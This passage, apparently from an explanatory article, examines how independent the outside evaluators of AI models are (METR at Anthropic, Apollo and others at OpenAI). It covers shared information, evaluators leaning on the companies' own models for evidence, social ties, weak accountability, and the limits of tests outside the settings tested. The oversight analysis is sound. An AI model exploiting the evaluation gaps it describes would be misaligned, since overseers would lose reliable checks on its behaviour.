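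None of the embedded teams has fully **separate information**, because the company creates the records they read. They can compare one record with another or run their own experiments on a model, but a colleague outside the team usually can't repeat the work. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to catch its own mistakes.

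**Error independence** is the hardest condition to judge. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data, so it may have relied on Claude for evidence about Anthropic, much as the investigators at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators and company staff can also share assumptions. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw over these ties. Such ties could make an evaluator reluctant to report a fault and could lead both sides to overlook the same one.

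OpenAI's use of four organisations with different methods should help a little, but the organisations are answering different questions, so they mostly will not check one another's answers. Two teams working separately on Apollo's four claims would reveal more about whether Apollo had missed something.

**Accountability** is weaker than any form of independence. Under the terms the companies have announced, an evaluator whose verdict proves wrong faces no fine, loss of licence or payment of damages. It could lose its reputation, and therefore future donations, but only if people can tell that it was wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about behaviour outside the settings tested. If a disaster follows a clean report, the evaluator can therefore say, often truthfully, that it had not examined the conditions in which the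 disaster happened.

The penalties evaluators face push them towards saying less. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements in return for access, so disclosing too much could presumably have legal consequences, while overlooking a danger would have none. An evaluator that annoys the company could also lose its access.

A public fund could pay the evaluators and assign them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, with a second team repeating part of the work. Companies would object to giving two teams access to their secrets, and few people are qualified to staff even one. But if people OpenAI had not chosen re-examined just one of Apollo's four questions, Apollo would have something to lose by being careless.
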